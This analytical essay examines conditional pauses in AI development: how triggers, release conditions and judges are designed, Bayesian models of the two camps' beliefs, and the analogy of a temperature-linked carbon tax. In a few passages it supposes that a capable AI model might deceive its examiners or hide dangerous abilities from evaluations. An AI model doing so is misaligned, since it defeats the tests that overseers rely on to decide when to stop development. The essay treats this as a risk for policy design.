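# Conditional pauses in AI development as a compromise between different values and different estimates of risk

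## Conditional pauses and the two sides they are meant to satisfy

A conditional pause is a rule that stops the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) if, and only if, specified danger signs appear. Companies or governments agree on the signs before anyone knows whether they will appear. Supporters present the rule as a compromise. People who want AI to advance quickly mostly expect that the signs will not appear, while people who want development to stop mostly expect that they will, so both might agree to the same rule.

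The proposal for a conditional pause took shape in 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but when the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing later that year, the organisers found nobody who would defend the request. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), an account of the debate, attributes this to the letter being a diluted compromise that people had signed to show support for one or another stronger position. A conditional pause is also a compromise, and it improves on the letter only if both sides want the conditional pause itself.

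### The parts of the rule

A conditional pause needs four elements. The trigger is the observable sign that starts the pause, along with the standard of proof for it. The response specifies what must stop and who must stop. The release condition is what developers must show before development may resume. The judge decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the release condition has been met.

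*Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a conditional pause for developers of the most advanced models. A pause begins when a model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can, for instance, find security holes in software, manipulate people or help to develop a biological weapon. Its developer then stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research. Other developers pause in the same way when they hear of the failure. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only once the model meets certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in who judges and enforces the pause: voluntary pauses under public pressure,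 an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests several developers' models, and a legal duty to test and to pause.

They don't specify what score counts as failure. They want a high bar for pausing, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also don't want to miss any dangerous model, and they call how to balance the two an open question. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But because "sufficiently" is vague, respondents with very different bars in mind could all have agreed.

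Governments can also act as the judge. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) applies the same structure to a treaty between states. The signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree in advance on what to do once AI development comes too close to a loss of human control.

### The alternatives

*Aim for conditional AI pauses*, an essay from the 2023 debate, made an early case for conditional pauses. Alexander identifies its author only as "AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab". If the pseudonym is accurate, the writer works for one of the companies that a pause would bind, but readers cannot check this. The essay ranks five policies, assuming that each could come about.

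| Policy | What happens | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Companies scale up as fast as they can and test for safety only where it costs no time | Bad: a drastic increase in existential risk |
| Iterative deployment | Companies release systems, watch for harm, then fix or withdraw them | Better than full speed |
| Conditional pause | Regulation halts improvement once standard tests show a set level of risk | Much better than iterative deployment |
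| Temporary unconditional pause | Governments ban models above a limit on computing power and lower the limit each year | Clearly worse than a conditional pause |
| Permanent pause | Governments ban all progress towards AGI, including the research | Perhaps the best outcome, but unrealistic |

The author's example of a trigger is an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A company would have to pause once its system could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and could resume once it showed that the associated risks would not arise. The temporary ban needs a falling limit because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps dropping, by the author's estimate about 3.3-fold a year. The author defends the conditional pause as a second choice, thinking that a permanent ban might be best but doubting that anyone can bring one about.

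Several reasons for preferring a conditional pause to an immediate temporary ban concern timing. A later pause leaves safety researchers with more capable models to study. It also gives society some practice with such models in the real world, which helps against misuse. It may last longer too, since clearer evidence of danger should strengthen the will to stop, though the author is very uncertain about this. A conditional rule is also politically easier to put in place, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

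For a compromise, the most important argument for conditional pauses is that they could win broad support. Most people, the author argues, can accept the principle "if an AI system would be very dangerous, don't build it". The remaining question is when a system counts as plausibly very dangerous. On this view, an unconditional ban is itself a conditional ban with an extremely strict trigger, which treats anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as too dangerous. A looser trigger, tied more plainly to harm, would face less opposition. This argument is persuasive but limited, because support for the principle does not imply support for any particular trigger. A poll on the principle would therefore reveal little about whether the two sides could agree on a test.

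The author concedes that an unconditional ban has some advantages over a conditional pause. It is easier to explain, easier to implement correctly and harder to game, and it carries less risk of coming too late. The author also gives weight to two objections that apply even to a conditional pause. The first is overhang, in which chips and methods keep improving during a pause and development may leap forward when it ends. The second is racing, in which less cautious developers use the time to catch up. The author thinks both are less bad than carrying on with a model that looks plausibly very dangerous.

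In Alexander's classification of the debate, the essay falls under the "surgical pause", whose supporters want to stop just before AI becomes dangerous. He notes that nobody may know when that moment has come. His example of how long to stop also shows why the release condition matters. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, he says, the West should pause for just under two years. That pause ends when the lead runs out, whatever researchers have learned by then, whereas the essay's pause ends when a developer can show that the risk will not arise, which could take far longer than any lead lasts.

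### Who the two sides are

The acceleration-favouring side is everyone who would go ahead without a pause, and the caution-favouring side is everyone who would pause now. Their reasons vary widely.

*We're not ready* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, is representative of the cautious side. Karnofsky wrote it as a private individual while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, between 10% and 90% if developers build sufficiently advanced systems soon and on something like the present course. He says that if everyone shared his views, there would be an immediate global pause covering larger models, better algorithms and the most relevant hardware, and the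 world might spend decades paused or moving in small steps. But he thinks a campaign for such a pause might produce only a partial one, in some countries or with large loopholes, and he is unsure whether that would help.

He divides the people who disagree with him into three groups. The first thinks the risks are distant or ridiculous. The second thinks they are real and near but expects enough progress on security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), partly because stronger models will help with that work. The third thinks the risks are real but perhaps small, and cares more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. He hopes all three groups could back a conditional pause.

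Members of that last group may disagree only a little about the probability of disaster, but they also weigh something else against it. Every position on pausing has an empirical part, which is the person's credence (the probability they assign) that going ahead is dangerous, and a moral part, which is a view about whose losses count and how much.

Two moral views recur in this literature. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who already exist matters. Delay then does serious harm, because people alive now will die waiting for the medicine and wealth that advanced AI might bring. On the impersonal view, future lives count as much as present ones, and the main thing to avoid is losing the whole long-term future. A delay of some years matters little by comparison.

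There is only a loose link between the person-affecting view, low credence in catastrophe and a wish for speed, or between the impersonal view, high credence and a wish for caution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary mortality. From the person-affecting view, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Olle Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead* (2026) that in some of Bostrom's cases the recommendation is to launch immediately at a 95% chance of doom. Somebody could therefore agree with the most worried forecaster about the odds and still want to go ahead. Bostrom often recommends a quick advance to AGI and then a brief pause before full deployment, which is not quite what either side is asking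 for.

The person-affecting view can also support delay. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the next step in AI would kill everyone. By that estimate, a five-year pause would give each living person 0.6 × 5 = 3 extra years of life in expectation, before subtracting what people would lose from the delay if the step would not have killed them.

The impersonal view does not lead straight to a pause either. Matthew Barnett's *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025) disputes that valuing the long-term future is a reason to fear an AI takeover. He argues that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would destroy everything of future value, but AIs that replaced humanity and built an advanced civilisation would still fill the universe with intelligent beings capable of creating enormous value. This assumes that the lives of such AIs would be worth as much as ours, which many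 readers will doubt. Still, the argument shows that the impersonal view supports caution only with further assumptions. Alexander favours short, well-designed pauses over long ones for a different reason. He gives AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but thinks it more likely than not that a world without AI would be dead or in deep decline within a century.

### The argument for signing now

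A brief version of the compromise argument appears in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A responsible scaling policy is a company's own if-then commitment: a pledge that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, with delay if they are not. METR calls such policies "desirable under both high and low estimates of risk", since development would halt where dangerous capabilities turned up and continue where the worries proved overblown. With its assumptions written out, the reasoning goes like this:

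1. The two sides differ on how likely it is that going ahead is dangerous.
2. Some observable sign tracks the danger. It usually appears if the danger is real and seldom appears if it is not.
3. Each side expects the sign to go its way.
4. Each side accepts the other's policy if the sign goes the other way.

Therefore both sides can sign now, before either has changed its mind.

Some testimony from the 2023 debate supports premise 1. David Manheim, who argued there for a regulatory pause, came away convinced that most of the differences between participants were about predictions "rather than about values", as Alexander quotes him. But the participants were a narrow group who already agreed that AI might be catastrophic.

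Premise 2 depends on the evaluations being sufficiently accurate, a condition METR emphasizes. METR adds that the science is very new, and that nobody can be sure of building measures that catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms. Advocates of a total stop have a deeper worry, according to Alexander. A sufficiently capable AI might deliberately deceive its examiners, so the absence of a warning would offer little reassurance when the danger was greatest.

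### A worked example

How far the argument succeeds depends on numbers, as a small example shows. Suppose the side that favours acceleration thinks there is a 2% chance that going ahead is dangerous, and the side that favours caution thinks there is a 60% chance. Both consider the same trigger and agree that it has a 90% chance of firing if the danger is real (its hit rate) and a 5% chance of firing if there is no danger (its false-alarm rate). Its miss rate is therefore 10%. All of these figures are assumptions, and no one has measured such rates for a real trigger.

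Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should hold once the evidence is in. If *p* is the credence beforehand, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the credence after an alarm is

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In 1,000 situations like the present one, the side that favours acceleration expects 20 to be dangerous. The trigger would fire in 18 of those and in 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so about 27% of the 67 alarms would be real. Of the 933 situations without an alarm, 2 would be dangerous, or about 0.2%. The side that favours caution expects 600 of the 1,000 situations to be dangerous. On that estimate, the trigger would fire in 540 of those and in 20 of the 400 harmless ones, so 96% of the alarms would be real. Of the 440 situations without an alarm, 60 would be dangerous, or about 14%.

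| | Acceleration-favouring side | Caution-favouring side |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in danger beforehand | 2% | 60% |
| Probability of an alarm | 6.7% | 56% |
| Credence after an alarm | 27% | 96% |
| Credence after silence | 0.2% | 14% |

Premise 3 holds here, but more strongly for the acceleration-favouring side. That side is over 93% sure that the trigger won't go off, so the rule seems to it to have almost no downside. The caution-favouring side gives the trigger only slightly better than even odds of going off, because it thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real and the trigger misses one real danger in ten.

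An alarm greatly raises both sides' estimates of danger but does not bring them closer together. It multiplies each side's odds of danger (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety) by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%, while silence divides them by about 9.5. Because both sides apply the same factor, the ratio between their odds never changes. In percentage points, an alarm widens the gap between their estimates from 58 to about 70, while silence narrows it to about 13. The compromise can still work because it requires the two sides to agree on what to do, not on the probabilities.

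Premise 4 concerns whether the sides agree on what to do, and the example leaves that open. The acceleration-favouring side will accept a pause at 27% only if that exceeds its action threshold, the credence in danger above which a person prefers a pause to going ahead. The caution-favouring side must also be willing to proceed at 14%, seven times its opponents' initial credence. That is far too high for some of its members, such as Karnofsky, who would end his ideal pause only when the next step carried negligible catastrophic risk.

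Karnofsky nonetheless supports conditional pauses, which suggests that premise 4 is stronger than some signatories need. He expects no pause at all without the rule, and he thinks the rule is better than that. He also reads it more loosely than its definition allows. He writes that agreeing that certain conditions would justify a pause does not mean agreeing that they are the only ones, and that the parties can revise the conditions later. A signatory who takes this view agrees to pause if the conditions are met, but leaves open whether to pause only if they are met. The side that favours acceleration may well notice, since the "only if" protects it from a pause without evidence. METR suggests an exception to the "if" as well. A developer's policy might allow it to continue past its own limits when rivals are pressing ahead and every other means of stopping them has failed, provided it first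 openly declares that continuing is no longer safe.

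## Why each side expects the evidence to prove it right

The third premise of the compromise argument is that each side expects the evidence to prove it right. If so, a rule that follows the evidence should attract both sides. An economist used this reasoning to design a climate policy almost twenty years ago.

### A tax that both camps could expect to win

Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist and prominent critic of mainstream climate science, proposed a carbon tax that would rise only if the atmosphere warmed (*Calling the Carbon Bluff*, 2007). He wanted to end a stalemate between people who thought deep cuts in emissions were urgent and people who thought they were a costly mistake, and he believed both could support his tax without changing their minds.

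He called it the T3 tax, after the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the air up to about 15 kilometres above the tropics. Climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm this region sooner and more strongly than the surface. McKitrick also took the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to mean that natural causes would not leave the same pattern. Two teams already estimated temperatures there from satellite data, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and one at a company called Remote Sensing Systems (RSS). The formula was:

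tax in US dollars per tonne = 20 × three-year average temperature anomaly

The anomaly is the departure from the 1979–98 average, in degrees Celsius, and McKitrick used the mean of the two teams' estimates. In May 2007 the UAH figure was 0.18 and the RSS figure 0.29, so the mean was 0.235, which gives a tax of $4.70. Governments would update the rate every year, use the revenue to cut other taxes and set no limit on total emissions.

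Even this short formula left room for dispute. McKitrick charged the rate per tonne of "carbon equivalent", while an earlier version, quoted by the economics site Econlib, charged it per tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the choice of unit changes the tax almost fourfold.

McKitrick expected activists to dislike the low starting rate until they considered how much it could rise. The IPCC's projections implied that the tropical troposphere would warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees per decade, which would add between $4 and $24 to the tax every ten years. At the top of the range, the tax could pass $200 by 2100. Skeptics could point out that the satellite average had risen by only about 0.08 degrees in the previous decade, a rate that would add $1.60 per decade if it continued. If the few solar scientists who forecast a cooling sun were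 right, the tax would fall to zero and might become a subsidy.

He concluded that the only people to lose from the tax would be those whose public positions differed from their private ones, such as a skeptic who secretly thought warming was a crisis, or an activist who wanted emission cuts for reasons other than warming. McKitrick's later restatement in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013) adds that investors in coal or wind power have a reason to exaggerate when their words can sway policy, but they gain nothing by exaggerating if only the temperature can change the tax.

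McKitrick thought the best carbon tax was zero, and he was open about liking the T3 tax partly because he expected temperatures to bring it there. In one online exchange he predicted a rate of $1.70 for 2025. He could offer activists a tax that might rise to $200 because he was confident it would stay low.

### Sincere reasons to refuse

A person can sincerely believe in a danger and still refuse such a deal because they doubt that a particular measurement will show it in time. Activists seem to have had this doubt more than skeptics did. Robert Murphy's critique of the tax, published on the energy-policy blog MasterResource, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who liked the idea and noted that most of the objections on his own blog came from people worried about the climate. They wanted to act before the evidence was in.

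Critics mainly objected that by the time a tax based on past temperatures becomes strict, the damage may already be under way. McKitrick replied that the tropical troposphere gives early warning, and that the slow part of the climate system is the ocean, as he argued in *Let policy follow science*, an op-ed in The Christian Science Monitor. He added that learning late is better than never learning, as he thought happened under policies with fixed targets. His main reply was that investors would respond now to warming they expected later, because a firm planning a pulp mill, for example, cares about the tax over the mill's whole life.

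That reply is weaker than it looks, because firms respond to the warming they themselves expect. If investors lean towards the skeptics, they will expect a low tax, and emissions will continue until measured warming changes their minds. Likewise, a company will prepare for a conditional pause only to the extent that it thinks the trigger might fire. McKitrick partly conceded this, saying that society needed to see some actual warming before climate policy became strict.

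Murphy objected that the two camps could never agree on the numbers in the formula. The tax had to start low to satisfy skeptics, then climb steeply with each small rise in temperature to satisfy people who feared catastrophe. But temperatures fluctuate naturally, and a steeper formula would make a chance warm spell more expensive if the skeptics were right. If the activists were right, natural cooling might hide the warming for five years and keep the tax far too low. McKitrick answered that averaging over one to three years would remove most of the noise, and that Murphy was comparing the tax with an unattainable ideal. He said every climate policy needs some estimate of the damage, and at least this one would correct itself.

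A longer average gives fewer false alarms but responds later to real warming, so it eases the skeptics' worry but worsens the activists'. Designers of a trigger for AI face the same trade-off when they decide how many failed tests should count as an alarm.

People also disputed which temperature measure the tax should follow. In the comments on *The T3 Tax* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog popular with skeptics, one reader cited the UK's Met Office for the view that a stronger sun would also warm the tropical troposphere more than the surface. If so, the tax would rise because of warming that emissions had not caused. Another proposed using the cooling of the stratosphere, the layer above, which he thought only greenhouse gases caused. McKitrick doubted that the sun could produce a trend as large as the models projected. He accepted that natural causes might push the tax up, but thought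 this would do little harm as long as the revenue funded tax cuts.

According to McKitrick, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that none of the temperature records was good enough to support the policy. McKitrick welcomed this as an admission and said scientists should improve the data before anyone imposed a climate policy. But poor data is not evidence of safety, and his answer puts the whole burden of bad measurement on the people who fear the danger. A negotiator who favours caution should expect to hear the same answer about tests of AI models.

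Several commenters predicted that the losing camp would explain the evidence away. One wrote that if the tropical air cooled, supporters of a carbon tax would blame soot or dust and insist on a high rate anyway. Another asked why people should pay more merely because the troposphere had warmed, for whatever reason. These two readers distrusted climate policy, so their comments are a poor guide to how activists would have behaved, but they show that people had thought of both excuses before any evidence came in.

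Murphy also doubted that Congress would ever lower a tax once it had come to depend on the revenue. McKitrick replied that other policies had the same defect, which is true but won't reassure a skeptic who would rather have no policy. In the Climate Audit discussion, McKitrick said he preferred no policy himself, because the people who benefit from a policy try to keep it after the reason for it has gone. People who favour acceleration can reasonably have the same fear about a pause, so they will care as much about the release condition as about the trigger.

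### The formula on recent data

The UAH team still publishes its readings. Spencer (2026), one of the scientists who produce them, lists tropical anomalies of 0.35 degrees for September 2025, 0.24 for both October and November, 0.19 for December, 0.09 for January 2026 and 0.03 for February. They average 0.19, and 20 times that is $3.80 a tonne.

This figure is a minimum, and the true tax is probably much higher. The team now measures anomalies from the 1991–2020 average, which is warmer than McKitrick's 1979–98 baseline, and each 0.1 degree between the two baselines adds $2 to the tax. The six months also leave out the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024, which a three-year average would include. The figure also omits the RSS readings, which ran warmer than the UAH ones in 2007.

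Still, the floor is more than twice the $1.70 McKitrick predicted for 2025. The projections he attributed to the IPCC implied that the tax would rise from $4.70 in 2007 to roughly $12 to $50 by early 2026. Only a calculation with three years of both series on the old baseline could show whether the tax would have reached that range.

The effect of any rule that refers to a published index depends on the index's baseline. The UAH team had ordinary scientific reasons to update its reference period, but a law that simply cited the team's anomaly would have cut the tax on the day of the update, even though the air was no cooler. Companies and evaluators also revise their tests of AI models, so a trigger defined as a test score needs either a fixed version of the test or a rule for converting old scores into new ones.

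The monthly readings also show why McKitrick wanted averages. If governments had applied the formula month by month, the tax would have dropped from $7.00 in September to $0.60 in February. Satellite and surface readings can also move in opposite directions. Spencer (2026) reports that the global satellite anomaly rose from 0.39 to 0.53 degrees between April and May 2026, while a surface estimate fell from 0.38 to 0.34. He thinks a burst of tropical convection probably carried heat from the surface into the air above. Even with averaging, the tax would still have changed over time. By one Climate Audit reader's calculation, the smoothed tax would have fallen from $6.00 in April 2005 to $4.69 in May 2007.

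No government adopted the tax. McKitrick kept working on it, and in *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (2011) he derived conditions under which a price tied to an observed variable comes close to the ideal price for a harm with long and uncertain delays. Most explanations for the tax's failure come from sympathisers. Steve McIntyre, who runs Climate Audit, gave it a negligible chance because it offered nothing to lobbyists and brokers. The economist David Henderson wrote in a foreword to McKitrick's 2013 restatement that no government showed any sign of relying mainly on a uniform carbon tax, let alone one tied to temperature. The Register (2013) reported that the idea alarmed some of the audience when McKitrick presented it at the House of Lords that year.

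There is probably a simpler reason as well. McKitrick told Murphy that his tax was close to doing nothing, because he expected the rate to start low and taper off. But skeptics in most countries already had a policy close to doing nothing, so they had little reason to campaign for a tax that would, if they were right, leave them roughly where they were. Activists expected the tax to become strict only after years of warming that they wanted to prevent. Both sides could expect the evidence to prove them right and still gain little from signing. Premise 3 is therefore not enough to secure the compromise, since people compare a deal with what they will get without it.

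### Why each side expects to persuade the other

McKitrick's claim that both camps would expect the evidence to favour them rested on intuition. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a closely related result about how people with different beliefs expect evidence to affect one another's views.

A person who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect evidence to shift her own credence in a particular direction, because if she expected it to end up higher, she should already have raised it. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. In the running example, the side that favours acceleration gives an alarm a 6.7% chance, so its expected credence after the test is 0.067 × 27% + 0.933 × 0.2%, which is the 2% it started with.

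The property does not hold for expectations about other people's beliefs. The caution-favouring side gives an alarm a 56% chance, so it expects its opponents' credence to average 0.56 × 27% + 0.44 × 0.2%, or about 15%, up from 2%. By the same calculation, the acceleration-favouring side expects its opponents' credence to average 0.067 × 96% + 0.933 × 14%, or about 19%, down from 60%. Each side expects the other to move a long way towards its view, but expects no change, on average, in its own.

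Each side expects the evidence to support it because good evidence tends to favour the truth, and each side thinks it is probably right. The trigger will raise the acceleration-favouring side's credence in the danger to 24% on average if the danger is real, and lower it to about 1.5% if it is not. The caution-favouring side thinks the danger is more likely to be real, so it expects a rise. No bias is involved, since two perfectly rational people with different starting points would make the same pair of forecasts.

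Kartik and his colleagues prove this for any two people, whom they call Anne and Bob, who know each other's starting beliefs and the properties of the test. Anne expects the test to bring Bob's average belief closer to hers, though not past it, and she expects a more informative test to bring it closer still. One test counts as more informative than another only if someone who doesn't know the truth could reproduce the second test's results by randomly scrambling the first's. When there are many possible states of the world, such as degrees of danger, the proof requires two further conditions. The higher the state, the more weight one of the two people must give it relative to the other. The possible results must also be ordered so that a higher result always favours higher states. When there are just two states, dangerous and not dangerous, both conditions hold automatically.

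The table shows how much the quality of the trigger matters in the example. All the rates are assumptions.

| Trigger | Caution-favouring side's forecast of the other side's average credence (now 2%) | Acceleration-favouring side's forecast of the other side's average credence (now 60%) | Acceleration-favouring side's credence after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: 60% hit rate, 20% false-alarm rate | 3% | 51% | 6% |
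| Running example: 90% and 5% | 15% | 19% | 27% |
| Strong: 99% and 1% | 40% | 4% | 67% |
| Perfect: 100% and 0% | 60% | 2% | 100% |

Each side expects to bring the other all the way to its own starting belief if the trigger is perfect, but to move the other only a little if the trigger is weak. If rational negotiators care only about persuading each other, both sides should therefore prefer a more accurate trigger.

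Kartik and his colleagues also show that both sides expect the disagreement to shrink on average. In the example, the gap is 58 percentage points before the test. The side favouring caution expects it to average 45 points afterwards, and the side favouring acceleration expects 17. An alarm would widen the gap, but both sides think the chance of no alarm is high enough to outweigh this.

The theorem claims less than premise 3 but holds under more conditions. It concerns averages, and an average can rise even when the sign will probably not appear. With the weak trigger in the table, the caution-favouring side puts the chance of an alarm at only 44%, yet it still expects its opponents to become slightly more worried on average. For premise 3 to hold, with each side thinking its own result is more likely than not, the trigger must be accurate and the caution-favouring side must be fairly sure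 of the danger.

The sides must also agree on what the trigger can detect, and for AI they may not. Suppose the caution-favouring side thinks that a capable model could hide its abilities from examiners, so that the real hit rate is 30%, while the acceleration-favouring side believes it is 90%. The caution-favouring side, still 60% sure of the danger, then gives an alarm only a 20% chance. It expects that there will be no alarm and that its opponents will be strongly reassured, lowering their estimate of the danger to 0.2%. The theorem does not cover this case, because Anne and Bob no longer agree on how the test works. A sincere and very worried person could refuse to sign here for the same reason that an activist could refuse the T3 tax.

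### Whether people really expect this

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested the theorem in an online experiment. They recruited about 600 adults in the United States and showed them twelve factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. Nine were neutral. The other three were politically charged and were about spending on foreign aid, economic growth under Democratic and Republican presidents, and the share of African Americans in the population.

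Participants first said how likely they thought each statement was to be true. They then received a hint, knowing whether it was of a kind that was correct 65% or 90% of the time, and gave a new estimate. About 200 people did only this. A second group of about 200 also saw another person's starting belief and hint, and predicted that person's new estimate. The remaining 200 or so, whose task matters most here, saw the starting belief that a set of earlier participants had shared and the accuracy of the hints, but not the hints themselves, and predicted the average new estimate. One in five participants entered a draw for a $10 bonus that rewarded accurate answers.

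Participants expected almost no average shift in other people's beliefs when those beliefs started within five percentage points of their own, as the martingale property implies. When the beliefs started further apart, participants expected evidence to pull the others towards them, as the theorem implies. On average, they expected the 65% hints to bring the others 12 points closer to their own starting belief, and the 90% hints 17 points closer.

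People therefore expect evidence to win others over, but they barely distinguish good evidence from poor evidence. Under Bayes' rule, Anne should never expect a 65% hint to move Bob's average belief by more than about 5 points, whatever their starting beliefs. If Anne starts at 80% and Bob at 20%, she should expect a 90% hint to move Bob by about 32 points and a 65% hint to move him by about 4. The experiment's averages cover many different pairs, so they are not directly comparable with this example, but participants clearly expected too much from weak evidence.

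Part of the apparent pull may come from expecting other people to move towards the middle. Participants who saw the hint predicted new estimates much closer to 50% than the ones people actually gave. Someone who expects others to move towards the middle will often expect them to move towards her own estimate, even if she has no particular faith in the evidence.

Accuracy did matter when starting beliefs were far apart. Agranov and Detkova estimate that participants expected more from the better hints once the gap exceeded about 34 points. The 58-point gap in the running example is well above that, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to build better tests for AI. But for the three political statements, accuracy made essentially no difference. Participants who saw the hints thought people would hold more tightly to their starting beliefs on those topics and pay less attention to new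 evidence. Three statements are too few to support firm conclusions about politics in general, and Agranov and Detkova call this part of their work preliminary.

If people think about AI as they thought about rhino horn, support for a trigger should grow as evaluations improve. If they think about it as they thought about foreign aid, developers could spend years making a test more accurate and gain few extra signatures, and a vague or unreliable trigger might attract as much support as a good one. The two sides would discover the difference between the triggers only after an alarm. If the alarm came from the weak trigger in the table, the side favouring acceleration would be only 6% sure of danger and probably unwilling to stop.

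The experiment is a limited guide to conditional pauses. Participants judged facts that the experimenters could check, knew exactly how reliable each hint was, and were not asked to sign an agreement. One result offers some hope about people with extreme views. Participants who said they were completely certain of a statement still revised their estimate to a median of 80% when the hint contradicted it, whereas strict Bayesians would not have changed theirs.

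### Optimism as a reason to wait

The same optimism can also delay an agreement. In his bargaining paper *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), the economist Muhamet Yildiz showed that parties who each expect to persuade the other may put off a deal. Kartik and colleagues connect the paper's logic with their theorem.

Suppose, in the running example, that the strictness of any deal on AI reflects the average of the two sides' credences, which is now 31%. The caution-favouring side expects that, after the test, its opponents' credence will average 15% while its own still averages 60%, so it expects the deal to reflect about 38%. The acceleration-favouring side expects its opponents' credence to fall to 19% while its own stays at 2%, so it expects about 11%. Each side therefore expects a deal after the test to suit it better than a deal today. They can't both be right, but as long as both believe it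 and delay does them little harm, both will wait.

A conditional pause partly solves this problem, because signing early doesn't require either side to give up the outcome it expects the evidence to justify. But the two sides must still bargain over the standard of proof, the release condition and who will judge the evidence, and each may hope for better terms once the other has seen more evidence. If they leave those terms for later, they will again have a reason to wait.

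Delay also hurts the caution-favouring side more. While the two sides negotiate, companies go on developing more capable systems, which is what the acceleration-favouring side wants anyway. The caution-favouring side believes the danger may arrive before an agreement is signed, so it has more reason to accept a loose trigger now. Its opponents, like the skeptics of the T3 tax, can hold out.

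## Which triggers both sides can accept

A person can be confident that the evidence will favour her side and still refuse to change course if it doesn't. The compromise argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that each side will accept the other's policy if the evidence favours the other side. Whether someone would accept it depends on how much risk she will tolerate and how far the trigger can change her estimate of the risk.

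### The action threshold

Suppose that going ahead is either dangerous or harmless, and that nobody knows which. If it is harmless, a pause has a cost *C*, which covers such things as medicines that arrive later and a lead lost to rivals. If it is dangerous, a pause averts a harm *H*, counted after subtracting what the pause itself costs. (The capital letter keeps this harm apart from *h*, the hit rate.) A person with credence *p* in the danger expects a pause to gain her *pH* and lose her (1 − *p*)*C*. She prefers to pause when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). Her action threshold is therefore

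*t* = *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm a needed pause averts to the loss an unnecessary one causes. Someone who thinks the harm is four times the loss has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the harm is 99 times the loss, the threshold is 1%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%. The ratio mostly reflects values, such as whether a person takes the person-affecting or the impersonal view, but it also depends on some facts, such as how much good advanced AI would have done during the pause.

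Medicine has a well-developed version of this reasoning. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and act on the result. They showed that the doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and test if it lies between the two. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. For AI, pausing corresponds to treating, going ahead to withholding treatment, and a conditional pause to testing first.

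A test is useless to someone who would make the same decision whatever the result. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would not think the test worth doing, because they would treat the patient either way.

### Two conditions for signing

Without a deal, the acceleration-favouring side would go ahead, so the rule changes what it gets only after an alarm. It should accept the rule if its credence after an alarm is above its threshold for pausing. The caution-favouring side would pause now, so the rule changes what it gets only if there is no alarm. It should accept the rule if its credence after seeing no alarm is below its own threshold.

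Suppose both sides in the running example have a threshold of 20%. After an alarm, the acceleration-favouring side's risk estimate is 27%, which is above the threshold, so it wants a pause. After silence, the caution-favouring side's estimate is 14%, which is below the threshold, so it is willing to proceed. Both sides therefore accept the trigger, and the fourth premise holds.

For this trigger and a person with an action threshold of 20%, Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold is about 1.4% and their test-treatment threshold is about 70%. Both sides' starting credences, 2% and 60%, lie between them. Someone who started at 1% would be only 15% sure of danger after an alarm and would still want to go ahead. Someone who started at 75% would be 24% sure of danger even if there were no alarm and would still want to pause. These two people could not make this deal, even though they have the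 same values as the people who can.

The conditions are easier to compare as odds. The side favouring acceleration starts with odds of danger of 1 to 49 and its threshold is 1 to 4, so an alarm must multiply its odds by more than 12.25. The side favouring caution starts at 3 to 2, and silence must divide its odds by more than 6. The trigger in the example meets both conditions, since an alarm multiplies the odds by 18 and silence divides them by 9.5.

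### The range of acceptable triggers

The triggers that both sides can accept are those that meet both requirements. At a hit rate of 90%, the side that favours acceleration needs a false-alarm rate below about 7.3%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the side that favours caution needs a hit rate above about 84%. To satisfy both sides, even a trigger that never gives a false alarm needs a hit rate of at least 83%, and even one that never misses needs a false-alarm rate of at most 8.2%.

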